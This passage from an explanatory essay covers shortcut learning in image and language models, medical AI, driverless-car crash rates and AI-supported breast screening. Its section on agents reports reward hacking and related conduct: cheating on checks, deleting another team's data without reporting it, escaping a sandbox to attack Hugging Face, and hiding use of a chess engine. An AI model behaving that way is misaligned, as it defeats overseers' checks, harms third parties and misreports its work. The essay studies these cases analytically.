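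| Misleading cue | Network uses both cues | Object removed | Background removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | 2 + 1.5 − 3 = 0.5 | 2 − 3 = −1 | 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 |
| Object only | 2 + 3 − 1.5 = 3.5 | 2 + 3 = 5 | 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 |
| Both | 2 − 3 − 1.5 = −2.5 | 2 − 3 = −1 | 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 |

Removing the object creates an error in the first row, because the car outweighs the background only when combined with the object. The lowest total still rises, from −2.5 to −1. Removing only the background makes every case correct, because the car outweighs the object. In this model, removing a cue never lowers worst-group accuracy, and developers can stop removing cues once the intended feature outweighs all the remaining ones combined.

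Real networks followed the pattern closely. Alavi took bird photographs with the usual background cue and added a watermark that matched the bird 90% of the time. Removing the background cue lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on photographs where only the watermark was wrong, but raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%. Removing both cues raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%.

The effects of multiple shortcuts may not always add up. *MiMu* (2025) reports that image models did worst after training with a background shortcut, better with a watermark shortcut, and in between with both. The watermark apparently reduced the models' reliance on the background.

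Alavi also found that learning to ignore some cues did not teach the network to ignore cues in general. With eight cues planted in the cat and dog pictures, randomising four of them reduced accuracy by 42.4 points on pictures where only some of the other four were misleading.

### Cues that nobody has named

*ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) describes a method meant to find shortcuts without labels for them. The method starts with held-out examples from different classes to which the network gives the same answer. It looks for features in the network's internal representation that these examples share and that are enough to produce that answer. Such features cannot define the class, so the method retrains the last layer to stop using them.

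| Data | Shortcut | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary training | With ShortcutProbe |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Waterbirds* | Background | 80.3% | 90.8% |
| CelebA (blond hair) | Gender | 45.6% | 83.4% |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | Race and gender | 22.0% | 75.0% |
| MultiNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | Negation words | 67.0% | 74.3% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | Mentions of identity groups | 58.5% | 79.9% |

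These are large gains, but the researchers already knew about all the shortcuts, and they needed group labels to measure worst-group accuracy. Part of the improvement comes from retraining on held-out data. On *Waterbirds*, a version of DFR without group labels reached 90.3%, and on the X-rays ShortcutProbe still helped when it used random features. Average accuracy on the X-rays fell from 90.8% to 79.0%. When Alavi ran ShortcutProbe on Spawrious, a set of generated pictures with misleading backgrounds, it did no better than ordinary training.

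Alavi's mistake-driven version of PEEL looks for cues that people can put into words. An image-and-text model describes pictures that were easy or hard for the network, and a language model lists possible shortcuts based on the differences. The method then edits each suspected cue and checks whether the network's score changes. It correctly identified the background in Waterbirds, both cues in UrbanCars and gender in CelebA.

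Removing these cues depended on good edits. When the method could choose from a library of exact edits, worst-group accuracy was 93.5% on Waterbirds and 94.1% on UrbanCars. With edits made by an image generator, it was 80.0% and 72.0%. On CelebA, generated edits gave slightly lower worst-group accuracy than ordinary training. Only 14% to 43% of the generated edits that passed an automatic check changed the kind of background.

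An edit that changes the bird as well as the cue can do more harm. In the experiment with backgrounds and watermarks, Alavi deliberately included bad edits, which replaced the bird but kept the old label. When these made up 5% of the edits and the training covered only the background, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%. Bad edits did less harm when the training covered both cues, but adding the penalty then lowered worst-group accuracy from 96.9% to 85.9% with 10% bad edits.

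### Language models

Researchers have tried to remove shortcuts from language models by changing both the training and the inputs. In *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed how much each example influences training. Each example pushes the network's weights in some direction. Their method compares this direction with the one that would improve results on a separate validation set, and checks whether the push comes mainly from the final answer instead of the reasoning before it. It then reduces the influence of suspicious examples and removes part of their push.

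They tested the method on a network with 3.2 million adjustable numbers, which is tiny for a language model. One task was to decide whether two numbers add up to at least 10, and the shortcut was to check whether the first number was at least 5. In the training data, 70% of the examples followed the shortcut rule and 30% followed the true rule. Across this and two similar tasks, accuracy on cases where the shortcut gave the wrong answer rose from 19.4% with ordinary training to 87.9% with the method. The paper's table of alternative settings gives 74.2% for what appear to be the same settings, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

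Nobody had to name the shortcut, but the 500 validation examples all followed the true rule, so they supplied the information that the training data lacked. None of the eleven methods compared simply added these examples to the training data. The experiment also did not test what happens if the validation set contains the same shortcut.

*Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that leaves the trained model unchanged. It edits each input to produce one version for every value of the cue, then averages the model's answers. Suppose a model has to tell attorneys from paralegals, and a biography's description of the job makes "attorney" 80% likely. If 95% of the attorneys in training were men and 95% of the paralegals were women, the ideal prediction from job and gender together would be 98.7% for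 a man and 17.4% for a woman. Averaging the two gives 58% whatever the person's gender. This is less confident than the 80% that the job description supports, but the averaged predictions still rank biographies in the right order.

They tried this on six models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters. Besides the biographies, the models judged solutions to maths problems, each shown with a user's opinion on whether the solution was correct. The cue matched the label 95% of the time in training, and the test reversed this link. The scores below give the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.

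| Task and training | Original input | Averaged over edits | Model trained without the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, trained on the whole text | 0.062 | 0.725 | 0.688 |
| Maths, trained on the label only | 0.077 | 0.676 | 0.791 |
| Occupation, trained on the whole text | 0.271 | 0.930 | 0.938 |
| Occupation, trained on the label only | 0.378 | 0.945 | 0.945 |
| Maths, no extra training | 0.113 | 0.609 | – |
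| Occupation, no extra training | 0.762 | 0.792 | – |

For the maths problems, the edits replace one fixed opinion with another, so the averaged answer cannot depend on which opinion the user gave, and the errors that remain have other causes. A language model has to rewrite the biographies, and its rewrites may leave traces of gender. In both cases, the method leaves the shortcut in the original model and does nothing about cues that nobody has listed.

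### Planted and natural shortcuts

The maths results without extra training are especially informative because those models already followed the user's opinion, though Matton and colleagues had not taught them to. Averaging over edits raised their score from far below chance to slightly above it, so removing a known cue can work on a shortcut that researchers did not deliberately train into a model.

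Li and colleagues found another natural shortcut in ImageNet. Many of its training pictures of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters, probably because they came from the websites of carton factories. When the researchers put a similar watermark on all the test pictures, a standard network's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. The watermark may have caused some of the fall by covering part of each picture, but watermarks with other text reduced accuracy by only 3 to 12 points.

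Larger models and more data reduced the reliance on shortcuts but did not remove it. When a watermark was added to the pictures, versions of CLIP, a model trained on pictures with their captions, lost 3.6 to 4.9 points of accuracy overall and gained 12 to 16 points on cartons. Their training data also contained cartons with watermarks. Last Layer Ensemble, trained on pictures with altered watermarks, textures and backgrounds, reduced the standard network's overall loss from 25.4 to 6.2 points. Augmenting only texture made the network slightly more likely to classify watermarked cartons as cartons, but many of the side effects on ImageNet were much smaller than those on UrbanCars.

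Experiments with planted cues can prove that a method fails, as the test with eight cues did, but success is harder to interpret. Experimenters tend to plant cues that they can describe, edit exactly and vary independently. In real data, cues can depend on one another, and changing one may also change something that matters to the task. In one of Alavi's text experiments, 12 kinds of rewriting raised accuracy only from 59.0% to 64.7% on sentences designed to defeat common shortcuts.

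Experimenters who plant shortcuts also know every one they planted, so they can tell when a repair has covered them all. Nobody has a complete list of the shortcuts in natural data. Researchers had been using ImageNet since 2009, but Li and colleagues did not describe the watermark in its carton images until 2023.

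## Shortcuts found in working systems, animals and people

Shortcuts arise without an experimenter's help. No experimenter added the watermark to ImageNet's pictures of cartons, and people found many of the best-known shortcuts by accident, when a system with good test scores failed in a new setting. These cases are a biased sample, because people investigate failures more often than successes.

### Cows and pneumonia

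Geirhos and colleagues describe networks that recognise cows on grassland, their usual setting in training photographs, but not on a beach. Networks also make the opposite mistake. One labelled a green, hilly landscape with no animals in it as a "herd of grazing sheep". Texture can mislead networks too. When researchers gave standard networks a picture of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant, the networks classified it as an elephant.

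The cue in a medical image may be much harder to notice than the grass behind a cow. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two hospital systems. On new X-rays from those systems, it had a 0.931 probability of ranking a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it. On X-rays from a third system, the probability was 0.815. According to Geirhos and colleagues, the network had learned to tell hospital systems apart almost perfectly, for example from a metal token on the scan. It could then use how common pneumonia was in each system to help predict which patients had it.

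A network can score well above chance at detecting pneumonia by identifying only which hospital an X-ray came from. Suppose two hospitals supply equal numbers of X-rays, and 30% of patients at the first and 2% at the second have pneumonia. A rule that ranks every X-ray from the first hospital above every X-ray from the second, and orders X-rays from the same hospital at random, has an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.76. Within either hospital, its AUC is 0.5, which is chance.

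A network may score lower at a new hospital because it relied on a shortcut or because the new X-rays are harder to read. To distinguish between these explanations, Zech and colleagues varied how strongly the hospital system predicted pneumonia in the training data. When they selected training X-rays so that pneumonia was ten times as common in one system as in the other, the network's score rose on those two systems but not on the third.

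Medical images offer many such cues. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) lists scanner artefacts, image resolution, hospital routines and patient characteristics that happen to go with a disease. The paper's tests included detecting fluid around the lungs when the diagnosis was linked to the patient's sex. How much the networks relied on the cue depended on how strong the link was in the training data, so a hospital cannot tell from another hospital's experience how much its own network relies on a shortcut.

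Auditors can also look for shortcuts by withholding the part of the input that should matter. Geirhos and colleagues mention networks that produce plausible image captions without using the images. If a model answers questions about photographs well without receiving them, many of the answers must be predictable from the questions alone. That is a flaw in the test, but the model might still use a photograph when it has one. To find out, auditors have to change the photograph but not the question and see whether the answer changes.

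### Walking to the car wash

A question that spread on social media in February 2026 led to an audit of this kind for language models. The question was whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash a car. All four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking, although the car has to be at the car wash. In a follow-up test of 53 models, only five answered correctly every time.

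Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, point out that a model might answer "drive" either because the car has to be there or because it tends to recommend driving. They therefore paired questions like this one with versions in which the hidden requirement does not apply, such as going to the car wash to buy a gift card. A model that takes the requirement into account should change its answer.

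They first tested seven models whose internal probabilities can be inspected, varying the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. Distance should affect the choice for a trip to a coffee shop but not for a trip to the car wash, where driving is always right. In all seven models, the preference for walking fell with distance in much the same way for both destinations, and the need to bring the car only shifted the whole curve towards driving. In six models the shift was too small at short distances, so they began to recommend driving to the car wash only at somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

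The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, gave the right answer at every distance, but its curve had the same shape as the others. Even for a coffee shop 10 metres away, its odds of choosing walking over driving were only about 2.5 to 1. The average effect of needing the car was enough to shift those odds to about 5 to 1 in favour of driving. On a broader set of questions with hidden requirements, its accuracy was 70.6%, the lowest of the 14 models Li and colleagues tested.

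For a more careful comparison, they wrote 100 pairs of questions that differ by a word or two. Changing "couch" to "lamp", for instance, replaces an object too heavy to carry with a light one. Five people judged every version, and a pair stayed in the test only if the edit changed which action they preferred. For some of the ten models, the table shows how often each chose the more demanding action, such as driving, in each version.

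| Model | When the requirement applied | When it did not | Difference (before rounding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 88 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 82 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 23% | 71 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 90% | 25% | 65 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 61 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 41 points |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 87 points |

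A model that always chose the demanding action would score 100% in the first column and zero in the last. Claude Opus 4.6 looks perfect on the questions that benchmarks usually include, but it applied the requirement in nearly a fifth of the cases that had none. The human figures are somewhat inflated because the same ratings determined which questions stayed in the test.

The original problem also remained. When an object had to be at the destination, the ten models chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 92% to 100% for other kinds of requirement. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, they recommended driving only 46% of the time.

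Neither size nor age reliably predicted which models did better. All four Qwen3 models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, recommended walking to the car wash, and the larger ones were not consistently closer to the right answer. DeepSeek V4 Pro did slightly better than the older DeepSeek R1, but GPT-5.4 did worse than the small Qwen3-32B. These were the models available in July 2026, before the release of GPT-6.2 Astra and other current models.

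Instructions such as "think step by step" barely helped. Li and colleagues tried three such instructions on four models, and only one of the twelve combinations gave a statistically reliable improvement of about 4 points. Asking DeepSeek R1 to imagine that the most prominent resource or place was unavailable made it apply absent requirements 31 points more often.

The audit could have gone wrong in a similar way. When the researchers had GPT-5.4 grade answers and told it which requirement the pair was about, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers to the versions without that requirement as wrong. Given only the question, the correct answer and the response, it made no mistakes. The order of the options could also be a cue, so the researchers varied which action came first. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) planted a bias in the answer options, and models that reason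 in internal states instead of words picked it up.

It is harder to establish whether the preference for walking is a shortcut in the strict sense. Short distances and walking presumably appear together in most text about errands, but nobody has compared the models' answers with the frequencies in their training data. Li and colleagues claim only to describe how the answers depend on the question.

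### Agents that pass the check without doing the task

An agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, for example by running commands on a computer. Many tasks end with an automatic check, and an agent, unlike a classifier, can change the files, the tests or the computer on which the check runs. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, defines reward hacking as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent.

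Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measured how often 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaging over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one run in which an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting this.

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
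|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Newer models mostly cheated less than older ones from the same developer. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5, and all the Gemini 4 models had cheating rates below 20%. The individual figures are imprecise, however, and the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

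In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found less variation among five OpenAI and Anthropic models. In its tests, a model must break into a simulated computer system and find a hidden string of characters while staying within stated limits. Models went outside those limits by searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems that were not the target, or probing the test software for the answer. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

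AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found no consistent relationship between how capable a model was and how often it cheated, which suggests that the details of training matter more than capability alone. AISI uses "cheating" without implying an intention to deceive. When its researchers asked the models about their prohibited actions, the models called these actions wrong less than half the time.

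Such behaviour has also affected systems outside the tests. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their isolated environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer.

### Whether cheating is shortcut learning

Reward hacking resembles shortcut learning because in both cases a system gets a good score without following the intended rule. But when an agent cheats to pass a check, its score is wrong even for the task being checked. The star-and-moon network, which went by location, answered every training example correctly and made errors only when the objects moved.

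Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, measured this discrepancy in 22 models on a cybersecurity benchmark. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating. The scoring system wrongly passed them on the other 15.4% of the tasks, under conditions in which it was supposed to work.

The two failures therefore need different remedies. More varied examples can reveal that a location rule is wrong, provided the labels are right. But if a check accepts cheating, adding more tasks with that check would reward the cheating again, so developers have to repair the check or add another that examines how the agent reached its result.

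The two can also occur one after the other. Developers train agents partly by rewarding results that pass a check. If the check has a loophole, training can teach an agent to look for loopholes, and the agent may then do so when a user wants the work done. The habit is then much like a shortcut, since it scored well in training and fails in use. Faisal cites research Anthropic published in August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour.

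Unclear instructions can lead a model to cheat, so a cheating rate alone does not show whether training produced the habit. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra had to play chess as a test of "your ability". The model used a chess engine, a separate program that plays far better than people do, in all 20 runs and never disclosed this in its final answer. Hoang then added a definition that required the judgements to come from the model's own thinking, and the model did not use the engine in any of five further runs. If it had still been using the engine half the time, the chance of this result would have been about 3%.

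Clearer instructions do not always stop models from cheating. Kouremetis listed the forbidden actions and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. The overall tendency to cheat fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight of the 22 models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four models cheated more when given a stricter prompt.

Seeing another agent's cheat accepted can also make an agent more likely to cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six models. When agents knew that work passing the visible tests would count as accepted, 33% cheated without an example to copy, compared with 94% of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat. The effect persisted on a new problem with no examples, where the cheating rate was 70% among agents that had seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those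 that had not. Training alone therefore did not determine how often the agents in these experiments cheated.

### From cases to rates

One well-investigated case can prove that a shortcut exists and explain how it works. The pneumonia detector case did both, because the detector's makers varied how strongly the hospital predicted the disease and saw the scores change. But even many such cases can't establish how common shortcuts are, because nobody knows how many systems people examined without finding one, or how many they never examined.

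A collection of complaints from users has the same limitation. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* contains 3,607 unverified public reports of agents misbehaving. A language model sorted them into categories and labelled 217, or 6.0%, as reward hacking. That is a share of complaints, not of tasks. The 217 reports would amount to one in about 4,600 tasks if they came from a million tasks, or one in about 4.6 million if they came from a billion. Users also tend not to notice successful cheating, so it may never lead to a complaint.

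Audits report cheating as a share of the logs or attempts examined, but the rates depend heavily on how the auditors look for it. Kouremetis cites an earlier audit by the US standards institute NIST, which found cheating in 0.3% of the logs from a similar benchmark. Kouremetis found it in about 15% of attempts, counting only those that passed. The audits covered different models, and NIST warns that its figures show what its current tool detected and are not absolute claims about any model. AISI treats its own rates as lower bounds because its automatic monitor may miss some cases.

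Efroni avoids the detection problem by building loopholes into tasks so that software can detect whenever an agent uses one. The count is reliable, but only for planted loopholes. The average in Gray Swan's tracker also depends on which 25 scenarios the company chose. It is useful for comparing models, but it doesn't estimate how often agents cheat across all the work people give them.

Estimating how common shortcuts are in classifiers would require a random sample of the systems in use. Auditors would have to decide what rule each system was meant to learn, then vary the possible cues one at a time. They would still miss any cue they had not thought of, such as a metal token in the corner of an X-ray.

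### Horses, rats and students

Researchers also use the name "Clever Hans" for shortcut learning. Hans was a horse in early twentieth-century Berlin that appeared to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was responding to slight, unintentional movements by the questioner. When the questioner did not know the answer, Hans usually got it wrong.

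Geirhos and colleagues tell a similar story about rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by the colours of its walls, although rats have poor colour vision. The rats were actually smelling the paint, and once the researchers controlled for smell, they could no longer tell the colours apart. The evidence is thin. One of Geirhos's colleagues or Geirhos himself heard the story in conversation with a researcher in the early 1990s, and the researcher confirmed it by email in 2019. The account includes no figures or experimental details.

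The rats made no mistake by their own standards, because they learned what they needed for the maze. Only the experimenters had intended it as a test of colour vision. An agent that passes a badly designed check is in a similar position. But if a pneumonia detector relies on which hospital a scan came from, both the doctor and the patient are worse off.

Geirhos and colleagues' human example is a student who memorises a chapter on Hannibal and does well when the exam asks how many elephants Hannibal's army had. Educational researchers call this surface learning, and it helps students in typical multiple-choice exams. But it is closer to storing the training examples than to learning a shortcut, since the student may fail if the exam asks about a fact not in the chapter.

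People's use of context is a better parallel, since they recognise objects faster in the surroundings where they expect them. But their answers change much less than a network's when the usual background is missing. The human raters in the car-wash study also made errors, choosing the demanding action in about 10% of the judgements where it was unnecessary.

Geirhos and colleagues suggest from examples like these that shortcut learning "may be a common characteristic of learning systems", both biological and artificial. The cases of a horse, some rats and a few student habits show that it is not unique to neural networks, but they are far too few to establish that it affects every learner, or that it affects animals and machines equally often.

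One version of the claim needs no examples. Someone who controls what a learner experiences, and decides afterwards which rule was right, can always make it look as though the learner took a shortcut. This follows from the earlier argument about two rules that agree on all the training data, which does not depend on how the learner works and so applies to a rat or a student as much as to a network.

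Learners do not always take an available shortcut, because some cannot use it. The convolutional network could not use location to tell stars from moons, and a rat without a sense of smell could not have used the paint's odor.

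## Measured error rates of machines and people

Records of driving and breast screening include the cases that went right, which collections of failures leave out. Driverless taxi companies log every mile, and screening programmes keep a record of every woman they examine. People and machines both drive cars and read mammograms, so researchers can compare their error rates directly if they count the same kinds of error on similar cases.

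### Injury crashes on city streets

Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several US cities. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares its cars' crashes with those of people driving in the same areas and publishes the results.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | People, per million miles | Reduction |
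|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The first row represents about 182 injury crashes, compared with about 1,023 expected if people had driven the same distance. The last row represents only about 3 crashes, compared with an expected 58. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere between about 85% and 99%, allowing for chance alone.

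The human figures, or benchmark, take four steps to construct:

1. Waymo takes crashes from police records, and miles driven from state traffic data, for the counties where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways.
2. It counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. The average crash in police records involves 1.8 vehicles, so counting crashes would make the driverless cars look nearly twice as bad as they are.
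3. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most, because crashes are more common in dense areas.
4. It raises the number of injury crashes to allow for the 32% that, by a federal estimate, people never report to the police.

Without the correction in the last step, the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles and the reduction would still be about 74%. The other two rows of the table don't include this correction, so they probably understate the human rate.

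The choice of cities matters more. Waymo's injury-crash rate varies only from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, but the human benchmark varies from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The reduction is therefore 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles. Moving more cars from one city to the other would change the overall reduction even if the cars drove exactly as before.

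The benchmark does not adjust for the time of day, although crashes are more frequent late at night. It also includes all human drivers, including drunk ones. A benchmark of sober, attentive drivers would be harder to beat, but nobody knows how many miles such people drive. The age of the cars explains little of the difference between Waymo and human drivers. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars in general and 90% fewer than recent human-driven models. Waymo's cars can also request information from remote staff in unusual situations, so the error rate measures the cars and staff together.

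The improvement varies by type of crash. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles where people would have had 404. They had 7 with pedestrians instead of 93. But they had 88 rear-end crashes where people would have had 169, a reduction of only 48%. Rear-end crashes now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. The counts include crashes regardless of fault, including those in which somebody else drove into a Waymo.

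The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, made its own comparison, described in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers went through several companies' crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes. They judged that an ordinary person would have reported only 22% of the remaining 736 to the police. The rest included crashes in which people complained of pain but left the scene.

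Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 64 police-reportable crashes, 68% fewer than people would have had. The results varied by city, from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Across all cities, the cars had 81% fewer injury crashes, very close to Waymo's own figure. This agreement supports the method, but the IIHS and Waymo studies both depend on the company's crash reports and mileage. IIHS could not calculate a rate for any other company because no other company publishes its driverless mileage.

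### Construction zones on freeways

Neither the 82% figure nor its benchmark covers freeways, where Waymo has driven too few miles for a comparison. The company stopped freeway driving in May 2026 after several cars entered sections closed for construction, and resumed in late July (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*). Some of the cars had driven past signs closing the ramps, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

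The mistake happened again on November 5, when three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a car in San Francisco tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from all freeways in the state. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) quotes the department as calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped its freeway rides in every other city, but continued as usual on ordinary streets.

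Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents had involved no injuries or collisions. None of them would therefore have counted as an injury crash, even if the comparison had included freeways. An injury rate measures harm that has already occurred, and a dangerous habit may not have harmed anyone yet after a small number of miles. The department was concerned that there were workers and equipment in the closed lanes.

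The incidents also show how a fleet's mistakes differ from those of individual drivers. People drive into closed lanes too, but one person's mistake is weak evidence of what the next driver will do. Three Waymo cars made the same mistake at the same place on the same day. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the company's two recalls in November covered all 4,488 of its vehicles. One recall was over closed freeway lanes, and the other was over cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals.

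### Breast screening

The Swedish MASAI trial provides better evidence than the driving comparison because it assigned cases at random. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial assigned 105,934 women either to this procedure or to one in which an AI system first rated the risk in each mammogram. One radiologist then read the lower-risk images and two read the higher-risk ones. The system also marked suspicious areas. The trial therefore compared radiologists with and without AI, and did not test AI working alone.

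Missed cancers are hard to count because nobody knows about them at the time. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) therefore waited for interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds, or within two years of the last one, in women whose screening found nothing. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* reports these cancers along with sensitivity, the share of cancers that the screening found, and specificity, the share of women without cancer whom it correctly cleared.

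| | Radiologists with AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial's main aim was to show that AI support was not much worse, or "non-inferior". The researchers had decided in advance to accept an interval cancer rate up to 20% higher than usual. The measured rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial met its aim. The result did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, because a difference of this size could easily arise by chance. The cancer news site ecancer nevertheless reported that AI support "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12% in the years following".

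The evidence that AI helps detect more cancers is stronger. ICT Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) cites earlier papers from the trial, which found that screening detected 29% more cancers in the AI group and that radiologists had 44% less reading to do. Specificity was the same in both groups, with about 800 false alarms in each.

It is less clear how much the extra detections help patients. The published rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, a difference of 76. But there were about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, a difference of only 11. Because the two groups were alike at the start, most of the other 65 or so extra cancers would probably have been found later without AI, at the next screening or afterwards, or would never have caused symptoms. Sensitivity rises in either case, but finding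 a cancer early can save a life, while finding a harmless one leads to unnecessary treatment.

The AI group had 75 invasive interval cancers, compared with 89 in the other group, and 38 larger or more advanced ones, compared with 48. These differences are somewhat encouraging, but Gommers and colleagues present them as descriptive, without a statistical test.

### Difficult diagnoses

Language models have beaten doctors by much wider margins on written cases. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into a step-by-step exercise. The participant starts with a short description of the patient, then asks questions and orders tests, each with a price, before making a diagnosis. Microsoft's system, which had OpenAI's o3 model play a panel of doctors, diagnosed 80% of the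 cases correctly. Experienced general doctors averaged 20% and spent more on tests.

These percentages are not error rates for ordinary medical practice. The journal publishes such cases because they are unusual, and the doctors in the study could not use search engines or other outside help. A general doctor would normally look things up, ask a colleague or refer the patient to a specialist. None of the patients was healthy, so the study could not measure how often the system would wrongly diagnose a serious disease in someone with a minor complaint. By contrast, more than 99% of the women in MASAI did not have cancer, as in any screening programme.

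### How much testing a low error rate needs

As errors become rarer, it takes more testing to show how rare they are. Suppose that a system has not failed in n independent trials. If its probability of failure is F, the chance of such a perfect record is (1 − F)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on F is the value that would make this chance just 5%:

(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05, so F ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 3,000 trials without a failure, for instance, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about one in a thousand.

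The RAND report *Driving to Safety*, by Kalra and Paddock, applies this to cars by treating each mile as a trial. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

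Waymo's total of 271.3 million miles is almost exactly this distance. People driving that far would cause about three deaths at the 2013 national rate, so even a record of no deaths would barely distinguish Waymo's cars from human drivers. Waymo therefore reports deaths and serious injuries as a single figure. The national rate also covers freeways and country roads, so it is only a rough guide to city streets.

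One death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two deaths raise it to about 578 million. Even a fleet with a death rate 80% lower than that of human drivers can fail the test, because it has only a 55% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers has a 5% chance.

Estimating a death rate takes much longer than showing that it is below some limit. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating the rate to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. The same hundred cars would need about 400 years to drive that far. If a fleet's true death rate were 20% below the human rate, their formula implies that the difference would become statistically significant after about 5 billion miles. Injuries are easier to study because they are about 70 times as common as deaths.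 Fewer than 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a fleet's rate of reported injuries is no higher than the human rate.

These calculations assume that the system and its conditions stay the same. A software update changes the system, so earlier miles are evidence about the new version only if the update did not make it worse. Waymo combines the miles from all its software versions because splitting them would leave too few for each. Miles driven in one setting are also weak evidence about another, as the freeway incidents show.

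### Failure rates too low to test

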